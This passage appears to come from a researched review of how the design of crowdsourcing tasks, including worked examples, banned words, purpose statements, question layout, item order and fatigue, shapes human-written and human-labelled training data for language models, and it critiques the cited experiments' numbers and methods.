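The experiment had only ten participants, and the paper reports no significance test. The percentages are consistent with 50 questions per version, so the same ten people probably wrote both sets, but the paper does not report which set they wrote first. Anyone who saw the examples first could have remembered them when writing without them, which would have made the measured effect smaller. The students may also have known the published datasets, and they had less reason than paid workers to find a formula and repeat it.

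This last difference could be why the published datasets contain even more of each pattern than the students produced with examples. The passages and the selection of workers may also have contributed. The students' results and the experiment by Jiang and colleagues, which varied the examples but not the sentences to rewrite, make it likely that examples cause part of the repetition. Nobody has measured how much of the repetition in the published datasets comes from examples. Parmar and colleagues acknowledge that they have no collection of naturally occurring questions for comparison.

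### What narrow data does to a model

A model trained on a narrow dataset may do poorly on other kinds of questions. For seven of the datasets, Parmar and colleagues fine-tuned models only on items with the dominant pattern, then tested them on items with and without it. They scored answers from 0 to 100 by their overlap with reference answers.

The smaller models in the paper averaged 55.9 on items with the pattern and 42.2 on items without it. The largest gap was on DROP, where the score fell from 75.7 to 31.8, or about 44 points. The paper reports this as a 58% drop, measured relative to the higher score.

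To check whether the items without the pattern were just harder, the researchers also trained models on the full datasets. The average score on pattern items hardly changed, at 56.4, while the average on other items rose to 52.4. On DROP, the score for items without the pattern rose from 31.8 to 78.9, slightly above the score for pattern items. Most of the original gap therefore came from what the training data left out, and more data of the same kind would probably not have closed it.

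Even after training on all the data, models scored about four points higher on items that followed the dominant pattern than on the others. Parmar and colleagues conclude that test sets full of this pattern make models look better than they are. The gap is modest on average but larger in some datasets. On Quoref, the fully trained smaller model scored 86.7 on pattern items and 73.1 on the others.

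Larger models did better, though less clearly than the headline averages suggest, because only the average for smaller models includes the DROP dataset. On the six datasets in both averages, training only on pattern items left a gap of 8.6 points for the smaller version of T5, a Google language model, and 4.4 for the larger. For BART, another language model, the gaps were 13.0 and 10.9 points. Even the larger T5 has only 770 million parameters, far fewer than current chatbots, so we can't tell from these results how much the problem affects today's models.

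### Rotating the material and banning words

Parmar and colleagues suggest that designers keep a pool of varied items from the data collected so far and show each worker a different random sample, but they did not test this. The pool would have to be more varied than the collected data. If 88% of the collected questions begin "how long" and each worker sees three drawn at random, about two in three workers will see only "how long" questions.

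A related method rotates the sentences that workers rewrite, not the worked examples they see. In *Outlier Detection for Improved Data Quality and Diversity in Dialog Systems* (2019), workers in each new round rewrote some of the most unusual paraphrases from earlier rounds, and a second group checked that the results were correct.

In *Iterative Feature Mining for Constraint-Based Data Collection*, Larson, Zheng and colleagues (2020) compared this with a method that bans overused words. After each round, they trained a simple classifier to recognize what each request was about, such as a bank balance or opening hours. They then banned workers in the next round from using the words the classifier relied on most, because those words were over-represented in that category.

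Workers reworded a question differently depending on which word was banned. Without any ban, they rewrote "What is the capital of Florida?" as sentences like "what is florida's capital". Those who could not use "florida" wrote "the sunshine state" instead. A ban on "capital" led one worker to ask for "the seat of government in florida", and a ban on "what" forced workers to restructure the sentence.

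The researchers then trained BERT, an earlier language model, to classify banking requests. They trained a separate model on data from each of four collection methods and tested every model on data from all four. The table gives the percentage of requests that each model classified correctly.

| Training data | Test: fixed prompts | Test: rotated prompts | Test: banned words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompts | 99.3 | 83.2 | 83.6 |
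| Rotated prompts | 98.7 | 98.4 | 80.9 |
| Banned words | 99.0 | 89.7 | 97.6 |
| Mixture of all three | 99.0 | 98.8 | 97.6 |

A developer who used fixed prompts for both training and testing would see a score of 99.3% and have no reason to suspect a problem. The same model failed on about one request in six when the wording came from another method. Rotating the prompts did not help with the banned-word requests, so the two methods seem to add different kinds of variety. A mixture of the same total size did well on everything, with almost no loss on ordinary requests. But the mixture had an advantage because its training data came from all three sources used for testing, so requests from real users would have been a fairer test.

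Larson and colleagues also banned certain words to produce harder test questions for five existing datasets. Raising the number of banned words from zero to six increased the vocabulary of the test questions by between 6% and 42%. With just two banned words, BERT's accuracy fell by 9 points in the median dataset and by 33 in the worst. Some of the new questions were odd, such as one about when a car needed "new shoes", so a model may fail less often in real use than on these tests. The phrasing sometimes became stranger as more words were banned, and the researchers suggest that banning two may be enough.

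Designers can also show workers a cloud of recommended words. *Effects of diversity incentives on sample diversity and downstream model performance* (2024) summarizes earlier crowdsourcing studies in which recommended words, banned words and rotated prompts all increased variety and improved the trained models. But recommended words influence workers just as examples do, so showing everyone the same word cloud may produce a new set of repeated phrases.

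### What writers of demonstrations see

These experiments used paraphrases and short questions. Someone writing a demonstration could imitate more features of an example, including its length, tone and order of points. Developers have published some of the material they gave demonstration writers, but experiments that vary the examples shown to these writers are much harder to find than experiments on paraphrases.

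For InstructGPT, OpenAI asked its contractors to write three kinds of prompt. For the first, they made up any task they liked, but were asked to keep the tasks varied. For the second, they wrote an instruction with several sample questions and answers. For the third, they wrote prompts to match uses that applicants for OpenAI's service had described. To protect the applicants' privacy, a different contractor first summarized the applications as vague, general tasks. Other people then based their prompts on these summaries, much as they would on a worked example.

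Databricks, a data software company, invited its employees to write the training data for its chatbot Dolly in 2023. They produced more than 15,000 prompts with responses. According to the company's description of the dataset, employees worked in eight categories, seven of them taken from the InstructGPT paper, and saw examples of each. They could consult Wikipedia for some categories, but the company told them to avoid all other websites and generative AI.

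Employees also saw each other's work. In Tech Brew's *Why Databricks tapped its entire workforce to write training data* (2023), chief executive Ali Ghodsi describes a "gamified" process that rewarded people for submitting examples and adjusting their colleagues' examples. Like the paraphrases that workers passed on in the experiment by Jiang and colleagues, a colleague's text might lead a writer further from the official examples. It might also spread a popular format.

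### When a chatbot supplies the example

Workers can also get a draft from a language model, whatever examples the designer has shown them. Many workers use the same few models, so their drafts can act as a shared example that the designer did not choose and cannot see.

Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, estimated that 33–46% of workers used a language model when summarizing research abstracts on Mechanical Turk. In mid-2025, Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, gave the same five-minute survey about drones to about 50 people on Prolific and about 50 on Mechanical Turk. They flagged 8% of the Prolific respondents and 83.7% of the Mechanical Turk respondents as probable model users, mainly because they had copied text out of the survey and pasted other text in. The survey did not collect training data, and the method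 can't separate people who asked a model for the whole answer from people who only had it correct their grammar.

The suspected model users gave similar answers. Asked whom they would like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 chose a scientist, compared with one of the other 153 respondents. Six of the 16 named Alan Turing. On a question about how drone operators should handle their data, suspected model users mentioned a median of four themes, compared with one for the other respondents, but their answers were more similar in meaning.

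The platforms may partly explain these differences. The researchers reported that 41 of the 46 suspected model users came from Mechanical Turk, while nearly everyone else came from Prolific. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk respondents had closely related internet addresses, so some may have been working together.

An earlier study, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023), avoids the difference in platforms because all its workers came from Prolific. Summaries that its classifier attributed to a model scored 45.6% for similarity to each other, against 27.1% for the rest. Part of that gap may arise because the classifier looks for a typical model style. The summaries attributed to a model were also more informative, keeping 40% of the essential keywords from the abstracts, against 31% for the rest.

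Model-written text can be more varied than text written by crowd workers. In *ChatGPT to Replace Crowdsourcing of Paraphrases for Intent Classification*, Cegin, Simko and Brusilovsky (2023) repeated Larson and colleagues' banking collection with ChatGPT in place of the workers. Without banned words, ChatGPT used 1,218 different words and the workers used 946. ChatGPT's sentence structures also varied more. Banning words raised the totals to 1,656 for ChatGPT and 1,487 for workers. However, ChatGPT avoided the slang and ungrammatical phrasing that real customers use, and about 5% of its paraphrases were oddly formal.

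This result probably depends on how the researchers used the model. They asked for five different paraphrases at a time and chose a setting that discouraged repetition. Workers who paste in the task once and accept the first answer do neither, so many of them may get much the same text. A count of different words also doesn't measure how similar the answers are. Crowd workers who copy a prompt closely use few different words, so a model can easily use more than they do and still give most people a similar reply.

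Asking workers not to use a model helps to some extent. In a second experiment, Veselovsky and colleagues randomly assigned 720 workers to nine combinations of requests and obstacles. With neither, the classifier's estimate of model use was 27.6%. It fell to about 16% when the researchers explicitly asked workers not to use a model and either disabled copying and pasting or showed the abstract as an image. A milder request to summarize the abstract "in your own words" had no clear effect, and the same kind of instruction failed to stop copying in the experiment by Wang and colleagues.

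Trying to stop workers from using a model can also make their texts worse. Among summaries that the classifier labeled human-written, those by workers whom the researchers had asked not to use a model contained fewer essential keywords. When Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, they still suspected at least 27.5% of respondents of using a model, and 29.4% gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" to a question about data policies.

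Researchers who notice model-written answers don't always remove them. In the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues, 25 of the 44 researchers who had seen such answers excluded them, and 12 kept them with a label. Six kept them without special treatment, so anyone who later trains a model on those datasets can't tell which texts a person wrote.

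## Scenario and purpose: what workers are told the task is for

Besides giving workers something to write or judge, a task may tell them whose point of view to take, what situation to start from, or what will happen to their answers. Designers often put all of this into one sentence, but the parts can affect the data in different ways:

- A role asks workers to imagine being someone, or dealing with someone, such as OpenAI's customer assistant.
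- A topic or situation suggests what to write about, as the restaurant scenarios of Wang and colleagues did.
- A purpose tells workers what the answers are for, for example that a developer will train an AI on them.

A topic mainly changes which texts enter a dataset, while a role or purpose can also change how someone judges the same text. The most direct evidence concerns purpose and comes from a bargaining game in which nobody wrote or rated text.

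### Bargaining with an AI watching

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people often turn down offers of less than about 30% of the total.

Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, used this game to test whether people choose differently when they know an AI will learn from them. They recruited 217 people on Prolific and randomly assigned them to a training group and a control group, which had 110 and 103 people after exclusions. They told everyone about a follow-up session in the next few weeks, but told only the training group that their choices would train an AI and that they would face this AI in the follow-up.

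Each participant then responded to 24 offers to split $10, each giving the participant between $1 and $6. Half the offers came from a partner labelled as an AI and half from one labelled as another person. The training group also saw a picture of a webcam and the words "Offer used to train AI" with the offers.

Rejecting an offer cost participants little. The researchers picked one round at random and paid 5% of what the participant had earned in it, so turning down $3 cost 15 cents if that round was picked and well under a cent on average.

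The training group rejected more unfair offers, which the researchers defined as $1 to $3. The two groups responded similarly to offers of $4 to $6.

Participants may have done this out of self-interest, because an AI that learned to make generous offers would benefit them in the follow-up session, which paid bonuses three times as high. In a second experiment, the researchers therefore added a group who would train an AI that only other people would face. The table gives the results of both experiments, with differences calculated from the test statistics and group sizes and expressed in standard deviations, a measure of how much participants varied.

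| Experiment | Whom the AI would face | People in training group | Drop in acceptance, $1–3 | Drop in acceptance, $4–6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | The participant | 110 | 0.36 (p = 0.01) | None (p = 0.58) |
| Second | The participant | 127 | 0.62 (p < 0.001) | 0.47 (p < 0.001) |
| Second | Other people | 107 | 0.69 (p < 0.001) | 0.29 (p = 0.04) |

The effects are moderate. The instructions for the first two rows were identical, and the gap between 0.36 and 0.62 could be due to chance. In the second experiment, the drop in the right-hand column came mostly from offers of $4, which the control group accepted more often. The researchers had classed $4 as fair, but some people training an AI apparently held it to a standard closer to an equal split.

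People who would never encounter the AI rejected unfair offers about as often as those who would encounter it in the follow-up, so personal gain there can't be the whole explanation.

Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, reported five experiments of this kind, which seem to include the first two. Each had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to WashU's press release *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* (2024).

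One of the five addressed the possibility that a webcam picture makes people feel watched, since people who feel watched may behave better whether or not an AI is learning from them. According to GovTech's *As We Train AI, Researchers Find It May Be Training Us*, the researchers removed the picture and the training group still gave up money. This weakens the objection but does not rule it out, because the notice itself could still have made people feel watched.

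### Why the change lasted

The researchers also invited participants back and told them that their choices would no longer train an AI. People who had trained one in the first session still rejected unfair offers more often than those who had not. According to GovTech, the sessions were two or three days apart and the first lasted about five minutes.

Treiman and colleagues conclude that the new behaviour had become habitual, but five minutes of play is little evidence for that. Participants may have remembered how they played and wanted to be consistent, or the first session may have changed their opinion of what a decent offer is. Either would produce the same data as a habit.

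Whatever the cause, this matters for anyone who employs the same workers on several projects. Someone who has spent a week rating answers for a children's tutor might then rate a general chatbot's answers somewhat more strictly, even if there is no mention of children in the new instructions. For the same reason, researchers who test purpose statements should give each worker only one statement.

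### What people were trying to do

In their 2023 paper, Treiman and colleagues favour the explanation that people want AI to be fair, even at some cost to themselves, but they list others. Participants may have expected other people to train a fair AI for them in return. The stakes may have been too small to make selfishness worthwhile, since people accept unfair offers more often when more money is involved. The researchers also never told participants how the AI would learn. It could have copied their choices, tried to make fair offers, or tried to earn as much as possible at their expense, and each possibility calls for a different response.

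The experiments did not ask participants about their motives. In the WashU release, Kool says that people "may not really be thinking about the future consequences" and that the task may only have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers.

*Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) reports three later experiments that set fairness against self-interest. This time the AI would learn to respond to offers, and either the participants or other people would make offers to it in a follow-up session. Participants who expected to bargain with the AI themselves had a reason to teach it to accept almost anything, because they could then offer it $1 and keep $9. Participants still rejected unfair offers, even though accepting them would also have paid more in the current session.

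Treiman and colleagues take this as a sign that people training an AI rely more on intuition than on deliberation. The result does count against the idea that they were calculating their own gain. But someone could also think carefully, decide that an AI should refuse insulting offers, and reject them, so we can't tell from the choice alone whether it came from intuition or a deliberate wish for fairness.

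Some people also misuse the chance to teach an AI. In 2016, Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay that learned from conversations on Twitter. Users deliberately taught it to post racist and antisemitic messages, and Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours. Workers hired for a task have less reason to sabotage it than anonymous strangers do, but telling people they are training an AI doesn't by itself determine what they will teach it.

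### Does it matter whether an offer comes from a person or an AI?

The two 2023 experiments labeled half the offers as coming from an AI and half as coming from a human, which also tested whether the claimed source changes people's reactions to the same offer. The label had no clear effect. In the first experiment, one analysis came close to the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.051) and another did not (p = 0.18). The second experiment found almost no evidence of an effect (p = 0.91 in one of its tests).

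Other research has found that people respond differently to AI and human partners. Most of the earlier ultimatum studies that Treiman and colleagues review found people more willing to accept unfair offers from an AI than from a person, but at least one found the opposite. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* reports that when the partner was an AI, people made choices that reduced payoffs in all five of its games, including an ultimatum game.

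Treiman and colleagues suggest that the plain silhouettes they used may have provoked weaker emotions than a photograph or an actor in person would have, and that people may be less engaged online than in a laboratory. If so, a small "written by AI" tag might have little effect on crowd workers, and a named author with a photograph might have more.

But applying these results to the rating of text is risky. People can judge a $3 offer by the amount alone, but they can't check every claim in a long answer about tax law, and may use the supposed author as a clue to whether it is right. An authorship label could matter more for text than for offers, especially when quality is hard to judge. In ordinary preference tasks, the worker usually knows that models wrote both answers, so a general dislike of AI text would lower the worker's opinion of both and might not change which one they choose.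 It could still bias the labels in datasets that compare human answers with model answers, if workers know or guess which is which.

### A better example or a less accurate record

The training group may have corrected their behaviour towards a norm that they wanted the AI to follow, and so given it a better example. They may also have given a less accurate record of how people behave. Both can be true of the same choice, and whether it helps depends on what the developer wants the model to do.

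Suppose that people ordinarily accept $3 out of $10 in 80% of cases and $4 in 90%. A negotiating model built to maximize its earnings should offer $3, because it would keep $7 in 80% of cases, or $5.60 on average, compared with $5.40 from offering $4. If workers who know they are training an AI accept $3 only 65% of the time, a model trained on their choices will offer $4 instead, because offering $3 would appear to earn only $4.55 on average. This helps a developer who wants a fair negotiator, but the model will underestimate how often people ordinarily accept $3, which is a problem for a developer who wants to predict what people will accept.

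Treiman gives the example of driving. People who knew they were training a self-driving car might drive with unusual care, but in a city where many drivers run short yellow lights, GovTech reports her as saying, an AI "might need to learn to run yellows". A car that stops where everyone else keeps going could be dangerous. The car could also learn from both kinds of driving, using ordinary driving to predict what other drivers will do and careful driving to decide what it should do itself, provided that the developer collects the two kinds of data separately and keeps track of which is which.

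The same applies to language models. When workers demonstrate how an assistant should answer, writing more patiently than they would to a friend is probably what the developer wants. But if the task is to write realistic customer messages, the same good manners would remove the rudeness and half-finished questions that the model will have to handle. A purpose statement such as "your messages will help an AI learn to serve customers" could encourage either the useful patience or the unwanted politeness.

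Correcting towards a norm also works best when people share the norm. In the ultimatum game, an equal split is an obvious standard. Treiman and colleagues contrast this game with kidney allocation, where people disagree about whether waiting time, age or urgency should count most. If workers correct towards different norms, a purpose statement may only add disagreement to the labels.

Researchers can find out which norm people have in mind by asking them. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) describes experiments in which participants judge how socially appropriate each possible choice in an economic game would be, where "appropriate" means what most people would agree is correct or ethical. If Treiman's participants had answered the same kind of question, researchers could have checked whether a training notice moves people's choices closer to the norm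 they report.

### How far this applies to labelling

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) cite the 2024 and 2025 papers for the claim that annotators sometimes "override their own judgments to instill desired norms into the learned models". They use this and other findings to argue that preference labels are more like survey answers than observations of fixed preferences.

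The general point is reasonable, but the participants in these papers were deciding whether to take money. In the game, what pays conflicts with what seems fair, so a norm can easily change someone's choice. A worker comparing two answers about South African politics gains nothing from choosing either one. Workers' ordinary judgements may already be close to the norm, in which case a purpose statement would change them less. But a worker who does see a conflict loses nothing by correcting the label, and so has little reason to leave it unchanged.

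Treiman's control group also differs from people who rate chatbot answers for a living, because it heard nothing about training an AI, while most of those raters know roughly what their ratings are for. A more useful experiment for them would vary the details, such as whether the model is for children or lawyers, or whether the labels will train a model or only measure what people like. The game experiments apply more directly to data that companies collect from people who aren't thinking about training, such as clicks and viewing times. Treiman said in a newspaper report carried by GovTech that she got the idea from her habit of swiping quickly past videos so that the algorithm would show her fewer like them.

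### PRISM: choosing a topic and instructing an AI

The PRISM dataset gave participants both topics and a role. Some conversations were unguided, some had to touch on the participant's values, and some had to be about a controversial issue. Participants wrote their own questions, so these instructions helped determine which subjects have preference labels. A dataset with only unguided conversations might contain few judgements about abortion, for example, and a reward model trained on it would have to extrapolate from judgements about other subjects.

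For the same reason, comparing ratings across the three kinds of conversation can't show how the instruction alone affected people's judgement. Scores may be lower in controversial conversations because people became stricter, or because the models gave worse answers to harder questions.

PRISM also included a survey with an open question that began "Imagine you are instructing an AI language model how to behave." It asked people to describe, in two to five sentences, the characteristics and personality traits that an AI should consistently show and anything they did not want to see. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analyzed the answers of all 1,500 respondents, English-speaking crowd workers in 75 countries. One researcher read every answer and recorded which values the respondent asked for or rejected.

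Respondents asked most often for truthfulness (49%), followed by warmth and helpfulness (23%), usefulness and politeness (22% each), and safety (21%). The most common objection, raised by 18%, was to an AI that is biased or tries to influence people's opinions.

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale conclude that people want different things, partly because most values were requested by fewer than a quarter of respondents. But the format of the question made low percentages almost inevitable, even if everyone wanted exactly the same things. Answers averaged 40 words, and by their counts each person requested fewer than three values on average, from a list of about 50. Only 2% asked for privacy, but the other 98% may still care about it.

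The authors describe the answers as "top of mind" preferences. Respondents took a median of 13 minutes to finish the survey of about 20 questions, and may have written whatever the news or a recent chatbot session brought to mind.

Their evidence of disagreement is stronger where people took opposite sides. Of the 229 respondents who mentioned human-like behaviour, 131 wanted it, 76 did not, and 22 had mixed or unclear views. Respondents also sometimes meant different things by the same word. Some of those asking for truth wanted expert sources, some wanted all sides of an argument, and some wanted unpopular opinions that they thought models were hiding.

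Even these figures depend on judgement. When a second researcher coded a tenth of the answers, agreement was 0.49 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

The question's wording probably also affected the answers. It mentioned professional assistance and storytelling as contexts in which an AI might behave differently, and Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale note that respondents often brought up the same two. It also asked for principles that the AI "will always try to follow", and respondents frequently used words such as "always" when asking for accuracy. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale suggest that this may reflect frustration with models that make things up, but respondents may also have been echoing the question. Since everyone saw the same wording, we can't tell from the data how much of the emphasis came from the respondents.

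People given the same role still answered different questions. Some wrote rules for society, such as protecting people from harm. Others described what they personally enjoyed, including one who wanted the AI to use "Gen Z lingo". A written answer shows this difference, but as Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale point out, a choice between two outputs doesn't let workers distinguish their personal preference from their view of the public good. A developer who wants one or the other has to ask for it, and could ask for both separately on a sample of items to see how often they differ.

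## Question wording and task layout when workers assign categories

Workers who sort texts into fixed categories write nothing, so they can't copy a prompt's phrasing. The question's wording can still influence which category they pick, much as survey answers about cigarette advertisements change depending on whether the question uses "forbid" or "allow". Kern and colleagues cite survey research showing that opinion questions are more sensitive to wording than factual ones. One plausible reason is that people often form their opinions while answering.

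Some labelling questions are nearly factual, such as whether a customer's message asks for a bank balance. Others, such as whether a tweet contains hate speech, are also yes-or-no questions, but careful people disagree about the answers. If labelling works like a survey, labels for the second kind of question are the most likely to depend on the design of the task. Kern and colleagues call this dependence "annotation sensitivity", and they also use the term for the resulting changes in models trained on the labels.

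### Five layouts for the same tweets

In one experiment, three workers labelled each of 3,000 tweets in each of five layouts. The layout and order of the questions changed but the definitions didn't, so the experiment doesn't test wording.

| Layout | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| One screen: tick hate speech, offensive language, both or neither | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
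| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then the same tweets for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then the same tweets for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

Workers used each label least often when everything was on one screen. Kern and colleagues suspect this layout is the most common in practice because it takes the fewest clicks. They suggest that some workers ticked one box and moved on without considering the other. The hate speech box came first, so this would explain the missing offensive-language labels better than the missing hate-speech labels. They also suggest that seeing the two categories side by side led workers to exaggerate the difference between them.

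The definitions may also have contributed, because they described offensive language as language that "does not meet the requirements of hate speech". A worker who saw both boxes together could reasonably have taken this as a reason to tick only one, although the tutorial then showed a tweet that was both. Kern and colleagues write that they should have included a sixth layout with the boxes in reverse order, which would have shown how much the position of the boxes mattered.

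When workers labeled all their tweets for one category and then went through them again for the other, they applied each label more often if its category came first. The difference was 4.6 percentage points for offensive language and 1.7 for hate speech. When workers answered both questions about each tweet before seeing the next, question order made almost no difference for offensive language and a 1.4-point difference for hate speech.

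Kern and colleagues report a test statistic of t = 5.93 for this last difference, which would make it very unlikely to be due to chance, but that value is hard to reconcile with the percentages. Even if all 17,950 labels in the two layouts were independent, a 1.4-point gap would give a t of only about 2.1, and accounting for correlation between labels from the same worker would normally lower it. The 7-point gap in offensive-language labels between one screen and two is large enough to pass this rough check.

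The layouts also produced different labels for individual tweets. Kern and colleagues took the majority label for each tweet in each layout and compared the layouts using Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement. For offensive language, alpha was 0.63 to 0.66 between the one-screen layout and the other four, and 0.70 to 0.74 among those four. At an alpha of 0.65, two layouts' majority labels differ for roughly one tweet in six. Agreement on hate speech was lower, between 0.48 and 0.60.

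Some of this disagreement would have appeared even with the same layout, because three different workers can produce a different majority. Individual workers also vary. In experiments on four language tasks, *Consistency is Key* (2023) reports that people gave inconsistent answers when they labelled the same items again. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of how often researchers write antitheses such as "rather than", two annotators unknowingly labelled 80 items twice. One kept the same label for 61 of them and the other for 67. Kern and colleagues did not run any layout twice with different workers, so their agreement figures have no baseline. The lower agreement of the one-screen layout on offensive language is still informative, since chance should affect all five layouts about equally.

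### Models trained on each layout

Kern and colleagues then fine-tuned a separate BERT model on each layout's labels, using 2,250 tweets for training and 750 for testing. They trained each model ten times from different random starting points and averaged the results. Their main score, balanced accuracy, is the average of a model's accuracy on tweets that have the label and its accuracy on tweets that don't, so random guessing scores 0.5.

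On test labels from all five layouts combined, scores for offensive language ranged from 0.772 to 0.802, with the model trained on one-screen labels scoring lowest. Scores for hate speech ranged from 0.681 to 0.704.

Models scored no higher on test labels from the layout they were trained on than on labels from the other layouts. If each layout had given workers a distinct idea of hate speech, models should have scored higher on labels from their own layout. Much depended on which layout supplied the test labels. Models for offensive language scored below average on one-screen labels, regardless of which layout they were trained on. This could happen if workers skipped the second box for reasons unrelated to the tweet, such as being in a hurry, because a model can't predict those omissions from the text. But one-screen labels gave the highest test scores for hate speech, so that layout isn't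 worse in every respect.

The models' predictions give clearer evidence that layout affected what they learned. For offensive language, the four models trained on labels from multi-screen layouts agreed closely with each other (alphas of 0.86 to 0.90) but less with the one-screen model (0.68 to 0.75). The multi-screen models also agreed with each other more than the workers' majority labels had, which suggests that training averaged out much of the random disagreement while the effect of the one-screen layout remained.

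This pattern does not appear for hate speech. When workers labeled offensive language in a first pass and hate speech in a second, their hate speech labels agreed least with those from the other layouts. But the model trained on those labels agreed with the other models about as well as they agreed with each other.

Kern and colleagues found no layout clearly superior and suggest using several in the same project. Layout would still affect the labels, but developers could measure the effects, and no single layout would determine the whole dataset.

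### When the first answer decides whether there is a second question

An earlier experiment by four of the same researchers found larger differences. In *Improving labeling through social science insights*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2022) also asked workers to identify hate speech and offensive language in tweets. Kern and colleagues give the percentages for three versions of the task and attribute the differences to splitting the task and to order. *Improving Label Collection Through Social Science Insights* (Eckman, Beck and colleagues, 2022) describes the versions in more detail, in slides with preliminary results from 1,007 Prolific workers who labelled 20 tweets each. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two.

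| Version | Hate speech | Offensive only | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the best of three categories | 41.3% | 40.0% | 18.7% |
| Hate speech first; offensive language only after a "no" | 46.6% | 35.4% | 18.0% |
| Offensive language first; hate speech only after a "yes" | 39.3% | 33.8% | 26.9% |

In both two-question versions, one answer to the first question let the worker skip the second. Workers labelled the most tweets as hate speech when that answer was "yes" to hate speech, and left the most tweets unlabelled when it was "no" to offensive language. Some workers may have chosen the answer that saved them a click, which would explain both results.

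Kern and colleagues cite survey research that found the same behaviour, with respondents giving false answers to shorten a survey. The data on tweets can't separate this explanation from a pure effect of order, because the question order and the chance to skip questions changed together. In Kern and colleagues' later experiment, no answer let workers skip a question and order made less difference, which gives some support to the shortcut explanation. A designer can avoid the problem by making every path through the questions equally long.

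### The items that came before

Workers also judge an item against the ones they have just seen. In Eckman and colleagues' slides, workers labelled moderately hateful tweets as hate speech 51% of the time after seeing less hateful tweets, but only 33% of the time after more hateful ones. This 18-point gap is larger than any difference between layouts in either experiment, although the slides don't include the number of labels or a significance test. The researchers warn that ordering items on purpose may backfire. For example, a developer who put the most suspicious messages first to find the worst cases quickly might make workers more lenient towards everything that followed.

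Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, found a similar dependence between consecutive labels in three existing crowdsourced datasets. A poor item could lower or raise the rating of the next one, and a worker who had just used a label could be more or less likely to use it again.

More recent but anecdotal evidence comes from *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), in which one annotator reported giving texts lower subjectivity scores after a run of highly subjective ones. Each annotator saw the texts in a different random order. This prevents the same neighbouring texts from pushing everyone's score for a text in the same direction, but it also makes annotators disagree more, because each compares the text with different ones.

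What workers do before they see the first item can matter too. In *Activating the Annotator*, Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026) asked 104 Prolific workers to rate ambiguous posts about immigration, religion or gender on a five-point scale of harm. Sixty of them first read a short story on a related theme, such as a public meeting about housing for migrants. They then discussed their own connection to the subject with a chatbot, which summarized the conversation in the first person. The other 44 went almost straight to the posts.

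The prepared workers rated harm at 3.12 on average, compared with 2.78 for the others (p = 0.03). They called 17.3% of posts "clearly harmful", compared with 9.5%. They also agreed less with each other, with an alpha of 0.07 compared with 0.11. Munir and colleagues consider two explanations for the higher ratings: workers may have drawn on experience they would otherwise have ignored, or they may have sensed that the researchers wanted them to notice harm. The team takes the lower agreement as evidence against the second explanation, but agreement would also fall if only some workers sensed what the researchers wanted.

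The preparation combined a story, a conversation and a personal summary, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered. The researchers also chose posts that people from different backgrounds were likely to read differently, and describe their effect sizes as an upper bound for ordinary collections of posts.

### Fatigue

Labels may change during a task because workers get tired, even if the items stay much the same. Kern and colleagues suggested that fatigue explained why models for offensive language did worse on test labels from workers who had labelled offensive language in their second pass. They did not test this, and hate speech labels showed no similar pattern. Workers in the second pass had already seen every tweet, so familiarity could also have changed their answers.

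*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) looks for fatigue in three annotators by measuring how many times in a row each gave the same label. The average run grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 labels in the training batch to between 1.7 and 1.9 by the sixth or seventh batch. The increase was consistent for two annotators and weaker for the third. Agreement also fell most steeply in the later batches, where long runs became more common. The longer runs may well come from tired annotators repeating a label without thinking, but runs also get longer when a batch contains more texts of one kind.

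The two annotators in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* showed no such gradual change. They labelled items in random order, and one label was "annoying". One annotator used it at a steady rate after the first fifth of the work. The other used it more in the second batch than in the first, but at a steady rate within each batch. The batches were labelled on different days, so a change of mood or standards between sessions seems a more likely cause than growing tiredness.

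Each study had two or three annotators, so these results are weak evidence about crowd workers in general. A better test would randomly place each item early or late in the task for many workers, then compare the labels it receives in each position.

### Instructions for marking important words

Chiang and Lee (2022) varied the wording of instructions in *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*. Workers received a text with its correct label and marked the words that mattered for that label. The texts were 100 film reviews, labelled positive or negative, and 100 multiple-choice questions about common sense.

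Chiang and Lee selected reliable workers by hand for this experiment because some people on Mechanical Turk had not read the instructions. In one preliminary round, workers needed only an approval rate (the share of their submitted tasks that requesters had accepted) above 80%. About 17% of this group's submissions on the common-sense questions had no words marked, although the instructions warned that the researchers would reject such submissions. The table shows the average share of words that the selected workers marked with each version.

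| Instruction | Film reviews | Common-sense questions |
|---|---|---|
| Mark each word that "supports" the label | 36% | 32% |
| Mark each word that is "critical for predicting" it | 29% | 43% |
| Extract the parts that "support" it | 32% | 30% |
| Extract the parts that are "critical for predicting" it | 38% | 36% |
| Mark each word whose removal would make you less confident of it | 21% | 20% |
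| "Parts that support", with examples that mark few words | 36% | 33% |
| "Parts that support", with examples that mark whole phrases | 45% | 38% |

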